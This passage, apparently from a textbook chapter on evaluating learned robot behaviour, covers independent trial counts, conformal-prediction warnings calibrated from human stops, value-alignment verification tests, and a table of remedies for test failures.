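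The trials also have to be independent, so repeating one trial 299 times isn't enough. Suppose a tenth of the cups a robot will handle are thin, and it always grips thin cups too hard but never other cups. Its true violation rate is 10%.

| How the tester runs the trials | Chance of seeing no violation |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen cup, 299 times | 90% |
| Ten randomly chosen cups, about 30 times each | 35% |
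| A new randomly chosen cup each time | Practically zero |

A tester who uses one cup in every trial learns a lot about that cup and almost nothing about others. To make a claim about new objects, the tester has to count objects rather than trials. The same is true of layouts and people. *Physical AI* warns that trials can also depend on each other when they share a setup or an operator, or are run continuously. Most builders can't find 299 different people or kitchens. They can run many of the trials in simulation, but the result is then a claim about the simulator.

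Published results rarely meet this standard. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that only 70 reported how many trials a success rate was based on.

Comparing two versions of a robot also takes more trials than people tend to expect. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, but there was still an 11% chance that the second was better. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy.

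### A warning learned from stops

A robot that passes the test will still meet situations the test didn't cover. Feldman and colleagues use stops to build a warning that catches a chosen share of future errors. Their method uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past cases without assuming they follow a particular distribution.

A person watches the robot, possibly in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The robot stores its state at each stop, such as its position and speed. For each stored state, it measures the distance to the nearest other one, and it sorts these distances from smallest to largest. If there are N stops and the designer will accept missing a share ε of errors, the alarm distance is number k in the sorted list:

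k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 25 stops and ε = 20%, k is 20.8 rounded up to 21. During use, the robot warns whenever the distance from its state to any stored state is at most the 21st smallest distance.

This works because, if a new error comes from the same source as the 25 old ones, its distance to its nearest neighbor is equally likely to have any rank among the 26. The chance that it is one of the 21 smallest is therefore 21 in 26, or 81%. Feldman and colleagues proved that the robot can use the same stops both as examples and to set the threshold, which helps when failures are rare. With 25 stops, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 26, or 3.8%.

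The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of 25 stops, so results from one unlucky set can be worse. It also covers only errors that this person would have stopped. If the person can't see that the arm is pressing too hard, the robot won't learn to warn about it.

The guarantee covers only misses, so a robot that warned constantly would meet it. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by subtracting the distance to the nearest state in a safe run, which makes the robot less likely to warn in familiar safe territory. The miss rate is still guaranteed, but the builder has to measure false alarms separately.

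In simulation, they tested the method on a drone that flew across a room with obstacles its planner didn't represent. It crashed in 52% of flights. With a warning based on 25 crashes and ε = 20%, there were no collisions in 50 test flights, although the warning went off often. The researchers then used the warning, with ε = 10%, to change how the drone flew. These are the collision rates over 50 flights:

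| What the drone did | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Original flight | 52% |
| Treated the suspected unsafe region as forbidden | 32% |
| On a warning, steered toward a recorded safe flight | 14% |

Treating the region as a limit worked less well because it changed where the drone flew, so the calibration no longer applied. The remaining crashes happened in places that the stored errors didn't cover, such as the corners of obstacles. A region calibrated for warnings may therefore not be reliable as a limit.

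The method also worked with camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights toward a gate and stopped 45 of them. Over 20 random splits of these flights, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen level. For a test with a real drone, a researcher flagged 52 of 100 simulated flights as unsafe. In 30 real flights with the modified controller, the drone avoided the unsafe behavior flagged in simulation, such as flying under a ladder, but its danger score sometimes crossed the threshold.

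All of this assumes that errors in use resemble the errors in the calibration data. When all the training flights started in one half of the room, the warning missed many more errors once test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the training flights had started there, the miss rate stayed close to the intended 5%. The theory allows for a large loss. If 10% of the errors in use are of a kind that never appeared in training, the guaranteed miss rate with 25 stops rises from 5% to about 23%. (The published theorem has its inequality reversed, but the proof gives this bound.)

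Two people can also stop the robot for different reasons. Feldman and colleagues suggest fitting a region to each person's stops and checking how well it covers the other person's. If the regions don't cover each other's stops, the robot can keep both regions and give a warning in either.

### A driving test for rewards

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) asked how short a test could be if it only had to show whether a robot's reward is good enough. They compared it to a driving test that any robot could take. A robot passes if every behavior that is best under its own reward is also best under the person's reward.

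Each question is about which of two trajectories scores higher under the robot's reward. A right answer means the weights lie on the correct side of a boundary, like the boundary a preference comparison sets in teaching. Many boundaries are redundant, so the test leaves them out. In a grid world with a goal, plain ground and water, two questions were enough. One checked that the robot's reward ranked reaching the goal above crossing more ground, and the other that it ranked ground above water.

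In a simulated driving task, the researchers built tests from a simulated person's answers. One test achieved perfect accuracy with only six of the 100 original questions. In a small pilot using real people's answers, accuracy was 72%. The quality of the answers limits the quality of the tests, which also assume that the person's reward is roughly a weighted sum of features.

Brown and colleagues also proved that a tester can verify a robot across an infinite family of environments with two queries. The environments share the same states and true reward, but the available actions and their effects can differ. This is less practical than it sounds because the tester must be able to build any environment, however strange, each query must return everything the robot would do there, and the robot must plan perfectly. On a real arm, two such queries could take an enormous number of trials.

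Later work addresses more practical versions of the problem. Larian and colleagues showed that feedback in one layout may not be enough to determine the reward, which is a reason to take test questions from several layouts. Trinh and colleagues have the robot estimate its own regret by sampling many rewards that fit the demonstrations and calculating how much its current policy would lose under each. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once it is confident that at least 95% of these losses are below a chosen threshold.

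In a study with 11 people and two simple simulated tasks, this method needed demonstrations in about a quarter of the possible states, while the other stopping rules needed 45% to 69%. In the driving task, 8% of people's demonstrations were not the best choice under the reward they were supposed to follow. If the robot lacks a relevant feature, its estimate can still be confident and wrong.

### What to do when a test fails

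The pattern of failures usually suggests what to change.

| Sign | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| Rewards that fit the corrections equally well lead to different behavior in a new layout | More teaching, in a layout where they disagree |
| The robot fails with new objects, but its features describe the difference | More teaching, with those objects |
| The person accepts forces that the robot avoids | More teaching near the limit |
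| No setting of the weights explains most of the corrections | A new feature |
| Similar pushes that the features explain poorly keep coming | A new feature |
| The guess for a limit runs to the edge of its starting range | A wider range first, then a new feature |
| The person judges two scenes differently, but all their features are the same | A new feature |
| A single violation could injure someone | A fixed limit |
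| People notice the problem only after the harm is done | A fixed limit |
| Acceptable behavior differs between people, and the robot can't tell who is present | A fixed limit that suits the most vulnerable person |

More teaching can't add a missing feature, and it is a poor way to prevent rare injuries, because the arm has to come close to hurting someone before a person can correct it. An engineer can use official contact limits and a risk assessment to set a fixed limit in advance, then check it with a force sensor instead of a person's hand.
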